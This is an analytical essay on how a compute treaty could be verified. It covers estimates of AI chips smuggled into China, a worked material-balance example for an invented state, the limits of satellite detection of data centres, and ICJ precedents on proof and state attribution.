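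Huawei's convictions included bank fraud, wire fraud and sanctions violations, according to *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival* (Frank, 2026). This part of the case resembles a front-company investigation. Prosecutors had long alleged that Huawei secretly controlled Skycom, a company that did business in Iran, while telling banks that Skycom was only a business partner. Their published allegations relied on ordinary corporate details, such as Huawei employees being able to sign for Skycom's bank accounts and Skycom's staff using Huawei email addresses.

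Bank records are well suited to proving such a deception because they preserve what the customer told the bank, when, and which transactions the bank then approved. Internal company records can show that the customer knew its statements were false. An investigator could similarly compare what a chip buyer told its bank with what it declared in its end-user statements.

Prosecutors also had people to explain the documents. Law360's *Feds' NY RICO Case Against Huawei Packs A Punch, Jury Told* reports that they promised jurors an insider's view of the company and relied on a top executive's deal with the government. The executive is almost certainly Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer. In a 2021 agreement that led prosecutors to drop the charges against her, she accepted a statement of facts that described her misleading HSBC about the Iranian business.

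Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, described the former employees who testified as people "with a bone to pick". He argued that prosecutors had presented isolated misconduct by a few people, in a company of more than 200,000, as a grand conspiracy. According to Sisak and Neumeister, he said Huawei had disciplined or dismissed employees who did wrong, and had recalled routers in the United States after copied Cisco code turned up in its software.

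The jury seems to have accepted some of this. It convicted Huawei of fraud and of conspiring to steal trade secrets, but acquitted it of conspiracy to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the charge prosecutors had used to make their broadest claim, that the whole business was a criminal enterprise. Heberlig's description of the acquittals as "a vindication" goes too far, because an acquittal means only that the jurors were not sure of guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and these jurors gave no reasons.

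A case about hidden compute would face a similar gap, because proof that ten companies bought smuggled chips would not by itself prove a national programme to hide them. This gap would be harder to close than the one in the Brooklyn case against Huawei. American law holds a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and partly for its benefit, so prosecutors could convict Huawei without showing that its leaders had ordered each act. That rule would not make the Chinese state responsible for the purchases of a private chip buyer in Shenzhen, who is not its employee.

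## From known diversions to a total

The criminal cases establish that particular chips left particular suppliers and, in a few instances, reached China. A government that accuses another of hiding compute needs a total, but most smuggled chips probably never appear in court files. The most detailed public estimate, from an April 2026 study by Epoch AI, is that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

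The study starts from a table of twelve alleged diversions, taken from indictments and press investigations, that total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI left out attempts known to have failed. The smallest entry is six chips that a college student handled. Company-1's servers and Megaspeed's missing chips make up nearly 90% of the compute in the table, and no court has decided how many chips reached China in either case.

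A total based on shipping documents alone would be very small. C4ADS searched Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At $25,000 per H100-equivalent, that is around 540 H100-equivalents, or less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS writes that its findings "almost certainly" understate the true volume.

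### Correcting for false reports and missed cases

Epoch AI makes two main corrections to the table. Some allegations will turn out to be false or exaggerated, so it assumes about 80% of the reported amount is accurate, with a 90% range from 61% to 94%. It then divides the result by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that investigators or journalists have found.

In a simplified version of the calculation, 80% of 282,000 is about 226,000 H100-equivalents. If that is a quarter of everything smuggled, the total is about 900,000. Other detection rates give very different answers:

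| Assumed detection rate | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million |
| 25% | 900,000 |
| 60% | 380,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 |

The study is inconsistent about which of these rates are plausible. Its main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, but a note gives 10% to 60%. The medians are almost the same (25% and 24.5%), so the choice of range hardly affects the central estimate. However, an upper limit of 60% instead of 80% would raise the smallest plausible total by about 100,000.

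Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI drew on figures for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and argues that the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The Hao Global case fits this argument, since its first shipment came to light along with the later ones. But tax authorities can audit a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much ordinary enforcement misses, and no one has done this for chip buyers.

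A single rate also assumes that investigators are as likely to detect a $2.5 billion scheme as a student with six chips. Suppose they find 80% of the volume in very large schemes but only 10% in smaller ones. After the 80% accuracy discount, the two very large cases would imply about 250,000 H100-equivalents and the other ten about 240,000. Nearly half of the 490,000 total would come from the ten smaller cases, which account for only a tenth of the volume in the table.

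Epoch AI's median from the diversion evidence is 530,000, compared with 900,000 in the simplified calculation, mainly because Epoch AI also discounts the cases individually. It counts between half and all of Company-1's servers and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the midpoint of each range reduces the table's total from 282,000 to about 191,000, and the same two corrections then raise it to roughly 610,000. Discounts on the smaller cases, or a Megaspeed range weighted towards zero, could explain the rest of the difference.

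### A second estimate from the resale market

Smuggled chips have to reach buyers inside China, so Epoch AI made a separate estimate from the number of sellers there and how many chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, and it generally assumed that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Values near the middle of those ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Some Chinese companies import chips themselves, so Epoch AI assumes that sellers handle about 82% of the trade, which raises the figure to nearly 150,000.

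The ranges matter more than the middle values because multiplying the two low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, while multiplying the two high ends gives 1.8 million. Epoch AI therefore ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly picking a value for each unknown from its assumed range and calculating the total. The spread of the results is the uncertainty range.

That spread depends on whether the sellers' volumes rise and fall together. If the computer draws one average volume for all the sellers, a single high draw inflates the estimate for the whole market and the range becomes too wide. If it draws each seller's volume separately, the high and low draws cancel out and the range becomes too narrow. Epoch AI combined the two approaches, using a shock shared across the market plus some variation for each seller.

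The resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The diversion method gives a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI blended the two, giving more weight to the diversion evidence because indictments contain specific quantities. The blended estimate has a median of 660,000 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The blended median is nearer to the resale figure, even though the diversion figure has more weight, because Epoch AI averaged individual draws from the simulations and both sets include some extremely large totals that pull the averages up. Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. They are not entirely independent, because five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in Epoch AI's list of resale evidence and both methods rely on some of the same newspaper investigations.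 The real uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the published range.

### Three estimates with shared inputs

CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk have published estimates too. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets. The CNAS row uses Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS results.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | No estimate | No estimate |
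| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS's chip count | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy large numbers of chips directly from server makers, and send some of them on to China. The median estimate was about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. Marketplace listings that CNAS collected implied a broadly similar figure, a stock of around 100,000 H100s that December, but CNAS doubted the listings.

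ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used the CNAS median of 140,000 chips for 2024 and ran a new simulation for 2025. It counted each of the 140,000 chips as one H100-equivalent because it reasoned that smugglers would choose the best chips available, but CNAS had assumed that only about two-thirds were H100s or H200s. Counting the chips this way alone adds about 37,000 H100-equivalents to ChinaTalk's total.

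ChinaTalk also reports that its median estimate for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, after the Supermicro-linked indictment. The indictment didn't change how many chips China had, so the increase reflects how little evidence there was to begin with.

Epoch AI's estimate is higher mainly because it assumes better chips, with more H100s and H200s in 2024 and about half B200s or B300s in 2025. The estimates are closer in number of chips. But Epoch AI took its range for the number of sellers in 2024 and its general range for their sales from CNAS. ChinaTalk used CNAS's result, and ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both used the same indictment and the same *Financial Times* report. The agreement between the estimates is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between three separate investigations would be.

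Repetition can make the numbers look even firmer. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure could be ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100-equivalents or Epoch AI's 466,000 physical chips. Epoch AI's figure represents much more compute, at 663,000 H100-equivalents.

Customs statistics offer a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have to deceive authorities outside China, but importing the chips is legal in China, so buyers have less reason to lie to Chinese customs. At $17,700 to $25,000 per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion difference would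 buy about 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents.

Some of the difference may not be smuggling. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where the goods are going next. If a server is assembled in Malaysia and sold through Singapore, China could record it as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records it as an export to Singapore. Some of the servers may also contain no AI chips. Even if the whole sum was smuggling, it covers only one route and would be consistent with any of the three estimates.

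### A material balance for State B

Consider an invented country, State B, that has promised under a compute treaty to declare all AI chips on its territory. To check the declaration, investigators draw up this material balance, in H100-equivalents:

| Item | Amount | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded imports | 1,000,000 | ±20,000 |
| Plus domestic output | 300,000 | ±45,000 |
| Minus retired chips | 100,000 | ±20,000 |
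| Minus declared stock | 1,150,000 | ±11,500 |
| Unexplained gap | 50,000 | ±54,000 |

Each uncertainty is one standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, the true value lies within that distance of the estimate about two times in three. The declared stock is uncertain because inspectors can check only a sample of it.

When errors are independent, they partly cancel out, so the investigators should not simply add them. They square each one, add the squares and take the square root:

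√(20,000² + 45,000² + 20,000² + 11,500²) ≈ 54,000

The gap of 50,000 is smaller than its uncertainty. If State B had declared every chip, measurement errors alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time, so the balance so far gives no real sign of hidden chips.

Now suppose investigators trace another 120,000 (±12,000) H100-equivalents smuggled into State B. The gap rises to 170,000, but its uncertainty rises only to ±56,000. The gap is now about three standard deviations from zero, and measurement errors alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 900 cases.

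The smuggling evidence helps much more than a modelled estimate would because it is precise. If the 120,000 figure had the same relative uncertainty as Epoch AI's total for China, its standard deviation would be roughly 75,000, and the gap would be less than two standard deviations from zero. To get an uncertainty of ±12,000, investigators would need invoices, delivery records and serial numbers for most of the chips.

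They would also have to check whether the recorded imports already included the smuggled chips. If the import figure came from foreign suppliers' records of sales to State B, chips sold to a front company in Malaysia would be missing from it and should be added. If it came from State B's own customs records, the same chips might already be there, as the Malaysian servers seem to be in China's statistics. Adding them again would count them twice, and that error would account for most of the gap of 170,000.

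### Why domestic output matters most

Domestic output accounts for about 65% of the total squared error. If investigators could halve the error in their estimate of domestic output, the uncertainty on the gap would fall from ±56,000 to ±40,000, and the gap would be more than four standard deviations from zero. Perfect import records would only reduce the uncertainty to ±52,000. Once investigators have good import records, they would therefore learn more from visiting a chip factory than from collecting invoices for another year.

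State B's ±15% margin for domestic output is probably too narrow. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had supplied about 904,000 H100-equivalents of their own chips, with a 90% range from 560,000 to 1.1 million. That range spans 540,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than ChinaTalk's total estimate for smuggling.

Epoch AI's separate analysis of Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, gives a sense of why outsiders find output so hard to pin down. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to about 880,000 H100s. It worked this out largely from the supply of memory that Huawei can put into the chips:

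- 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can supply in quantity
- 430,000 with high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled before the export controls or obtained through smuggling in 2025
- 240,000 with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 with memory smuggled in 2026

Each line depends on further assumptions. To estimate the stockpile, for example, Epoch AI assumed that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million memory stacks that Chinese firms had bought, and that 80% of its chips survived packaging. To estimate smuggled memory, it looked for unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and converted the extra money into memory at $15 a gigabyte. Epoch AI calls this second estimate highly speculative.

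Foreign procurement records can still help estimate chip production while a factory depends on foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought roughly $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, which limits how many chips it could make from them. But Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026, and as Chinese factories take over, a growing part of the supply will leave no records abroad. Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China, measured by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

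### Innocent reasons for a gap

The standard deviations cover errors of measurement. They don't cover the possibility that the two sides are counting different things, which could produce a large gap without anyone hiding a chip:

- Chips may be on a ship, in a warehouse or at a server factory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database of who owns the world's AI chips, counts most of them when the chip company delivers them to its immediate customer, which may be a server maker. Installation can come weeks or months after the final delivery.
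- Chips may have burned out without anyone recording it. ChinaTalk's estimate makes no deduction for chips that have failed.
- The two sides may convert chips into H100-equivalents differently. The rated speed of a Huawei chip may be well above what it achieves in practice, and Huawei's 910C can't natively run the 8-bit calculations that the usual conversion relies on.
- A company in State B may have bought chips and installed them abroad.
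- The chips may have passed through State B on the way to another country.

Delays alone could explain State B's entire gap. The compute sold worldwide each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If State B's imports have grown at the same rate, about 7% of all the compute it has imported arrived in the last month. That is over 70,000 H100-equivalents, more than the first gap of 50,000. If State B declares only working chips and takes two and a half months to install them, about 170,000 would be missing from its declaration. The accuser should therefore ask for delivery and installation dates before it says anything in public.

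ChinaTalk's median estimate for the compute that Chinese users can reach remotely in other countries is about 1.03 million H100-equivalents (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than twice its estimate for smuggling. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Grunewald also worked on the CNAS estimate, so the two are not independent sources on smuggled chips. If a treaty counted only chips on a state's territory, an accuser who included the remote share by mistake would greatly overstate the state's undeclared compute.

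### Who owns the world's chips

Another way to look for hidden compute is to assign every AI chip to an owner and see what remains. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China as a group. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

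These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's slower H20s alone, so 1.12 million is very unlikely to be the number of physical chips in China.

Epoch AI links 78% of the world's AI compute to its owners without following individual chips. According to its *Methodology*, Nvidia discloses roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, and Epoch AI divides that share among Microsoft, Amazon and the others using analysts' estimates and the companies' spending. This works well because ownership is so concentrated, with five American companies holding 71% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's estimate, but it works poorly for a medium-sized cloud company in Malaysia.

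Epoch AI's figure for China excludes smuggled chips. Nvidia records those chips as sales to other buyers, so most are probably among the 3.36 million H100-equivalents attributed to smaller buyers. If smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, about a fifth of that category would be there. An investigator could start with those buyers and ask each to show where its chips are.

Knowing who owns chips also reveals little about where they are. A newer Epoch AI database uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips ended up. By these estimates, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Inspectors can use national shares like these to check a state's declared total, but not to find the buildings that hold the chips.

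### What satellites can find

Finding an undeclared site would be much stronger evidence than a gap in chip records. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and conclude that finding hidden capacity is the task most likely to fail as sites get smaller. They estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites only down to about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100-equivalents.

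The limit comes mainly from cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt site needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A one-megawatt site, with about 1,000 H100-equivalents, can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive outside equipment.

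The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to find data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and other sources.

A state that wants to hide its chips can also conceal them better than the owners of those sites, who weren't trying to. It could put the equipment underground, or generate its own power so that no electricity company has a record. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

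State B could spread its 170,000 H100-equivalents over 34 sites of 5,000 each. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, so each site would be below the limit. More compute will also fit under the limit over time. Scher and Thiergart cite growth of about 1.6 times a year in chips' performance per watt. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 26,000 in two years.

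A satellite search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that State B has no hidden chips. It would be evidence against a single secret site holding all 170,000 chips, which would draw far more than 10 megawatts, but not against dozens of small sites. Satellites are more useful once purchase records or an informant point to a particular town, because analysts can then compare a few buildings closely instead of searching a whole country.

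### From a gap to a probability of cheating

The one-in-900 figure is the chance of seeing a gap of three standard deviations if State B is honest and measurement error is the only thing that can go wrong. It does not mean that State B is 99.9% likely to be cheating. The accuser wants to know how likely State B is to be hiding chips given the gap, which also depends on how common cheating is and how often honest states have gaps for innocent reasons.

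Suppose that, before seeing the balance, an analyst puts the chance that a state like B is hiding chips at 5%. Suppose also that 80% of states hiding chips would show a gap this large, while 4% of honest states would, mostly because of delays and differences in counting. A gap this large is then 20 times as likely if the state is hiding chips as if it is honest.

Of 1,000 such states, 50 would be cheating, and 40 of those would show the gap. The other 950 would be honest, but 38 of them would show it too. Of the 78 states with a gap, 40 would be cheating, which is 51%. After seeing evidence that looked overwhelming, the analyst has gone from thinking State B is probably honest to thinking it is about as likely to be cheating as not.

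The result depends heavily on the starting probability. An analyst who began at 1% would end at 17%, and one who began at 20% would end at 83%. Two governments could therefore agree on every number in the material balance and still disagree about whether State B had broken the treaty.

More independent evidence can bring the analysts' estimates closer together. If inspectors then found an undeclared data centre, and such a find was five times as likely in a cheating state as in a compliant one, the analyst who started at 5% would raise their estimated probability of cheating from 51% to 84%. A second estimate of the same smuggled chips from the same invoices should barely change that probability.

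## Proof and attribution before an international court

A government that has assembled purchase records and a material balance may want a ruling from judges the accused state can't dismiss as the accuser's own. The obvious forum is the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states. The ICJ has never decided a case about computing power, but it has ruled on secretly laid mines and smuggled weapons, which raised many of the same evidence problems.

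### Getting both states into court

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can hear a case only if both states have consented. Some states accept its jurisdiction in advance for disputes in general, but the United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s and the People's Republic of China has never accepted it. Two states can also agree to submit a particular dispute, as Britain and Albania did in 1948 for the dispute decided in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). A treaty can also contain a clause that sends disputes about it to the Court. The Gambia relied on such a clause, Article IX of the Genocide Convention, when it accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya minority, and the Court allowed the case to proceed in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022).

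When the United States and China joined the Genocide Convention, both opted out of Article IX, which lets the International Court of Justice rule on disputes under the convention. A similar clause in a compute treaty would help only if neither country opted out again. The clause would also cover only breaches of the treaty, so the judges could hear evidence about smuggling but couldn't rule on whether a buyer had broken American export law.

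A claimant may face objections like those Myanmar raised when The Gambia sued it under the Genocide Convention. Myanmar argued that The Gambia was not the real applicant, that no dispute had existed when the case began, and that The Gambia had no standing to sue. The International Court of Justice rejected all three arguments and held that every party to the Convention has a legal interest in the others' compliance. If members of a compute treaty owed their duties to one another in the same way, a small state with no AI industry could bring a case using records from American suppliers.

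The Gambia had also sent Myanmar a diplomatic note a month before it filed, and Myanmar hadn't answered. A claimant in a compute case should likewise write to the other government about the specific discrepancy before filing. A reply might resolve the discrepancy, since many have innocent causes.

### Who has to prove what

A state that asserts a fact normally has to prove it, even if that state is the respondent. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), Iran sued the United States for destroying Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf. The United States claimed self-defence after Iranian missile and mine attacks, so it had to prove that Iran was responsible for those attacks, and it failed. In a compute case, the claimant would have to prove that the chips existed and that the respondent had not declared them. If the respondent claimed that it had re-exported 3,000 of them to Brazil, it would have to prove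 the re-export.

Proving that something did not happen is harder. In the *Diallo* case (2010), about a businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had expelled, the ICJ recognised that an individual often can't prove that officials failed to follow a procedure, while the officials can usually produce the paperwork if they followed it. A claimant alleging a missing declaration could similarly argue that if the state had included a particular data centre in its total, it should have a ledger entry for it.

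### How sure the judges must be

The ICJ has no single standard of proof. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), it required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity and for attributing such acts to a state. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide, it required proof at a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

The International Court of Justice kept to this approach in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, decided on 19 November 2026. Marko Milanovic, a scholar of international law, writes in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the required level of certainty still depends on the seriousness of the charge, and that "fully conclusive" has in practice meant the same as the criminal standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt".

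Nobody knows where a compute case would fall on this scale. Leaving 2,000 chips out of an annual report sounds like an administrative breach, but running a secret national programme to build forbidden AI systems sounds much graver, so the judges would probably want better evidence of it. A claimant therefore has a reason to choose the narrower accusation even if it believes the broader one. An analyst's 84% probability for the invented State B would fall well short of "fully conclusive", though it might persuade judges who applied a lower standard.

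Doubts also add up across the six links from sale to breach. Suppose the judges are 90% sure that the chips arrived, 90% sure that they exceed the declared total and 90% sure that the state is responsible. If these doubts are independent, the chance that all three conclusions are right is only about 73%. Judges don't normally multiply probabilities, and tend to decide each fact in turn, but the calculation shows the risk for a claimant whose evidence is only fairly good at every step.

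### What Corfu Channel allows

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers, *Saumarez* and *Volage*, struck mines in Albanian waters. Britain's main theory was that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's help. Karel Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two ships at the port of Šibenik shortly before the explosions. The International Court of Justice didn't decide whether he was telling the truth. Even if he was, he hadn't seen the mines being laid, and the judges treated what others had told him as mere allegation. They wrote that such a grave charge "would require a degree of certainty that has not been reached here". Similarly, a dock worker who saw servers being loaded onto a ship in Penang would not have seen where they were installed.

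Britain also argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever had laid them. The Court refused to infer this merely from Albania's control of its waters, and said that such control does not shift the burden of proof. But it recognised that a victim state often can't get direct evidence from territory that another state controls. It therefore allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided that the inferences still "leave no room for reasonable doubt".

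They then looked at two sets of facts. One was Albania's behaviour. It had watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. When British minesweepers found the minefield in November, Albania protested about the minesweepers but not about the mines. It opened no inquiry, whereas Greece immediately set up a commission to investigate the explosions.

The other set of facts concerned whether anyone could have laid the mines unnoticed. Experts appointed by the Court estimated that the work would have kept the minelaying ships in the area for at least two hours, and the nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore. The experts sent out a motor ship without lights on a moonless night, and observers at a monastery on the coast saw and heard it. The judges concluded that Albania must have known about the minelaying. They held it responsible for failing to warn approaching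 ships, although they never found out who had laid the mines.

*Corfu Channel Case*, an editorial comment in a law journal, argued that this approach had in practice shifted the burden of proof. That seems too strong, since Britain won only after experts had tested its theory on the spot. But the decision suggests how a claimant could prove that a government knew about a data centre. A 100-megawatt site needs a large grid connection and usually a building permit. The claimant could show, for example, that a state-owned electricity company connected the site, that ministry officials attended its opening, and that the government expelled the reporter who found it for exposing it. Neutral experts could check whether the grid operator might have missed such a load, much as the naval experts tested what the coastal lookouts could see.

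The inference is much weaker for small sites. Five hundred chips in an office building draw well under a megawatt, and a government could easily fail to notice them. Chips stored in a warehouse draw no power. The judges also couldn't determine from one large site how many other chips the state held.

### What a matching serial number proves

In April 1988 the American frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts* hit a mine in the Persian Gulf. The Americans found other mines nearby whose serial numbers matched those of Iranian mines, including mines found aboard the *Iran Ajr*, an Iranian ship that US forces had captured the year before. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Iran and Iraq were at war and both were laying mines, so finding Iranian mines nearby didn't prove that Iran had laid the one that damaged the ship.

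Chip serial numbers can be more informative because a supplier's file may tie each number to one server and one buyer. Suppose inspectors in the accused state switch on a server, read its electronic serial number and find that a Texas company bought it for a supposed Thai customer. Someone clearly diverted the server, but the judges would still need to know when it arrived, who brought it in, whether the government knew, and whether the declaration already included it. If the state had declared its chips by serial number, the judges could answer the last question by checking the list.

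The mines near the frigate also show the risk of generalising from a match. If inspectors find 40 servers from a consignment of 1,000, the other 960 may be in the country too, but the smuggler could have split the consignment among several customers. A freight record showing that all 1,000 travelled together would help the claimant more than another ten matches from the same room.

### When a pattern is enough

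A claimant who can't find a government order to hide chips might instead point to a pattern, such as ten companies in the same country all buying through front companies and using false labels. The *Bosnian Genocide* case sets a strict test for proving genocidal intent from a pattern. The pattern must be one that "could only point to the existence of such intent" (quoted in *Intervening to Make an Inference*, 2026). In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the Court clarified that genocidal intent must be the only inference the judges could reasonably draw, so they can ignore far-fetched alternatives. *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (Martin, 2026) notes that the evidence met this standard for Srebrenica in the Bosnian case but for no events in the Croatian case.

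The judges in the Myanmar case applied the same test but split nine to six. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the majority found many features of the military operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations", which was Myanmar's explanation. The six dissenters did not doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious abuses, but they considered forced displacement and collective punishment to be reasonable explanations too. Milanovic, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), thinks the Court kept its strict test but found the facts more flexibly than before.

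This test was designed for genocide, and judges might not use it for a reporting breach. If a treaty simply required a state to report every chip, the state's motives might not matter. They would matter if the claimant alleged that the government had deliberately concealed chips, but the smuggling cases are poor evidence of that, because deceiving an American supplier doesn't show an intention to deceive a treaty inspector. A Chinese buyer who wanted only to get around American export controls would also use a front company, a false Thai address and "adapter" labels, and might then report every chip to Beijing.

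Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, notes that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference but doesn't have to be the state's only intent. The same distinction would help the claimant here, since a government might help companies evade American controls and also want to keep the chips out of its declaration. To prove the second aim, the claimant would need evidence of concealment that made no sense as a way of deceiving the Americans. For example, if a ministry deleted servers from its own domestic register the week before a treaty inspection, that would be hard to explain as export-control evasion.

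### When a state withholds documents

An adverse inference is a conclusion that a court draws against a party because the party held back evidence in its control. The ICJ has been reluctant to draw one. Its statute lets it ask for documents and take formal note of a refusal, but it cannot compel a state to produce them. In *Corfu Channel*, it asked Britain for secret naval orders about the passage of British warships through the channel. Britain refused, and the Court declined to draw an adverse inference from the refusal.

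Bosnia had a similar experience when it sought complete copies of minutes from Serbia's Supreme Defence Council, parts of which Serbia had blacked out. The Court refused to request them, observing that Bosnia already had extensive evidence from the Hague tribunal trying individuals for crimes in the Yugoslav wars. It acknowledged Bosnia's suggestion that it might draw its own conclusions from the missing passages, but did not expressly draw any. The Court's vice-president dissented, partly because he thought the full minutes could have clarified Serbia's role.

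Before the Myanmar ruling, Opinio Juris' *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (2026) argued that the judges should weigh adverse inferences from obstruction alongside satellite images, witnesses and documents. In its judgment, the International Court of Justice addressed Myanmar's non-co-operation when considering how much weight to give the evidence.

The World Trade Organization has stated the rule more clearly. In *Canada–Aircraft* (1999), Brazil complained about Canadian subsidies for regional jets. The panel hearing the case asked Canada how its export-credit agency had financed a sale to an American airline, and Canada refused to say, citing commercial confidentiality. The Appellate Body, then the WTO's highest court, held that Canada had a duty to answer and that a panel may infer from a refusal that the missing information would have hurt the refusing state's case. It regarded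 such an inference as ordinary reasoning from the facts, not a punishment. Brazil still lost the point, because although the Appellate Body said it might well have drawn the inference itself, it found no legal error in the panel's decision not to.

A claimant in a compute case should ask for specific documents and explain why they must exist. A state could easily refuse a request for "all records of AI chips" as too broad. It would find it harder to refuse a request for one building's electricity bills from the month when 200 traced servers allegedly arrived. If the state withheld those bills, judges might reasonably infer that someone had switched the servers on, but they would have no basis for inferring that the state had another 50,000 servers elsewhere.

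### Estimates and ranges

Judges can sometimes rule without an exact count. In *Armed Activities*, a case about Uganda's invasion of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the International Court of Justice found Uganda responsible in 2005 and set the compensation in 2022. Congo blamed Uganda for about 180,000 civilian deaths, but the Court thought the evidence supported a figure between 10,000 and 15,000. It couldn't calculate the damage precisely, so it awarded overall sums "within the range of possibilities indicated by the evidence". These came to $325 million, less than 3% of the more than $11 billion Congo had claimed.

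The ICJ's award to Congo included $60 million for looted gold, diamonds, timber and other resources, for which Congo had asked about $1 billion. Experts appointed by the Court estimated the quantities from incomplete production and trade figures. This is the closest the ICJ has come to estimating an illicit flow of goods, and it suggests that judges will use modelled estimates but choose cautious ones.

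But Uganda's responsibility no longer depended on those numbers, because the Court had established it 17 years earlier. In a compute case, whether there was a breach at all might depend on the quantity. Suppose a treaty caps a state at 2 million H100-equivalents and the best estimate of its holdings is 2.2 million, with a range of 1.8 to 2.6 million. The judges couldn't find a breach by picking the middle of the range, because the state might be 200,000 below the cap. If the treaty instead required the state to declare every chip, proof that it had left out even one data centre would establish a breach, and the judges could use a range later to decide how serious it was.

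### Whose conduct was it?

The *Nicaragua* case (1986) shows that evidence of smuggling through a country may not be enough to hold its government responsible. The United States had justified its support for the contra rebels partly by accusing Nicaragua of arming guerrillas in El Salvador. The ICJ accepted that weapons had passed through Nicaragua to El Salvador until early 1981, but found too little evidence that the Nicaraguan government was responsible for the traffic. The judges also pointed out that the United States had failed to stop the flow despite its vast resources, so Nicaragua's much poorer government might well have failed too.

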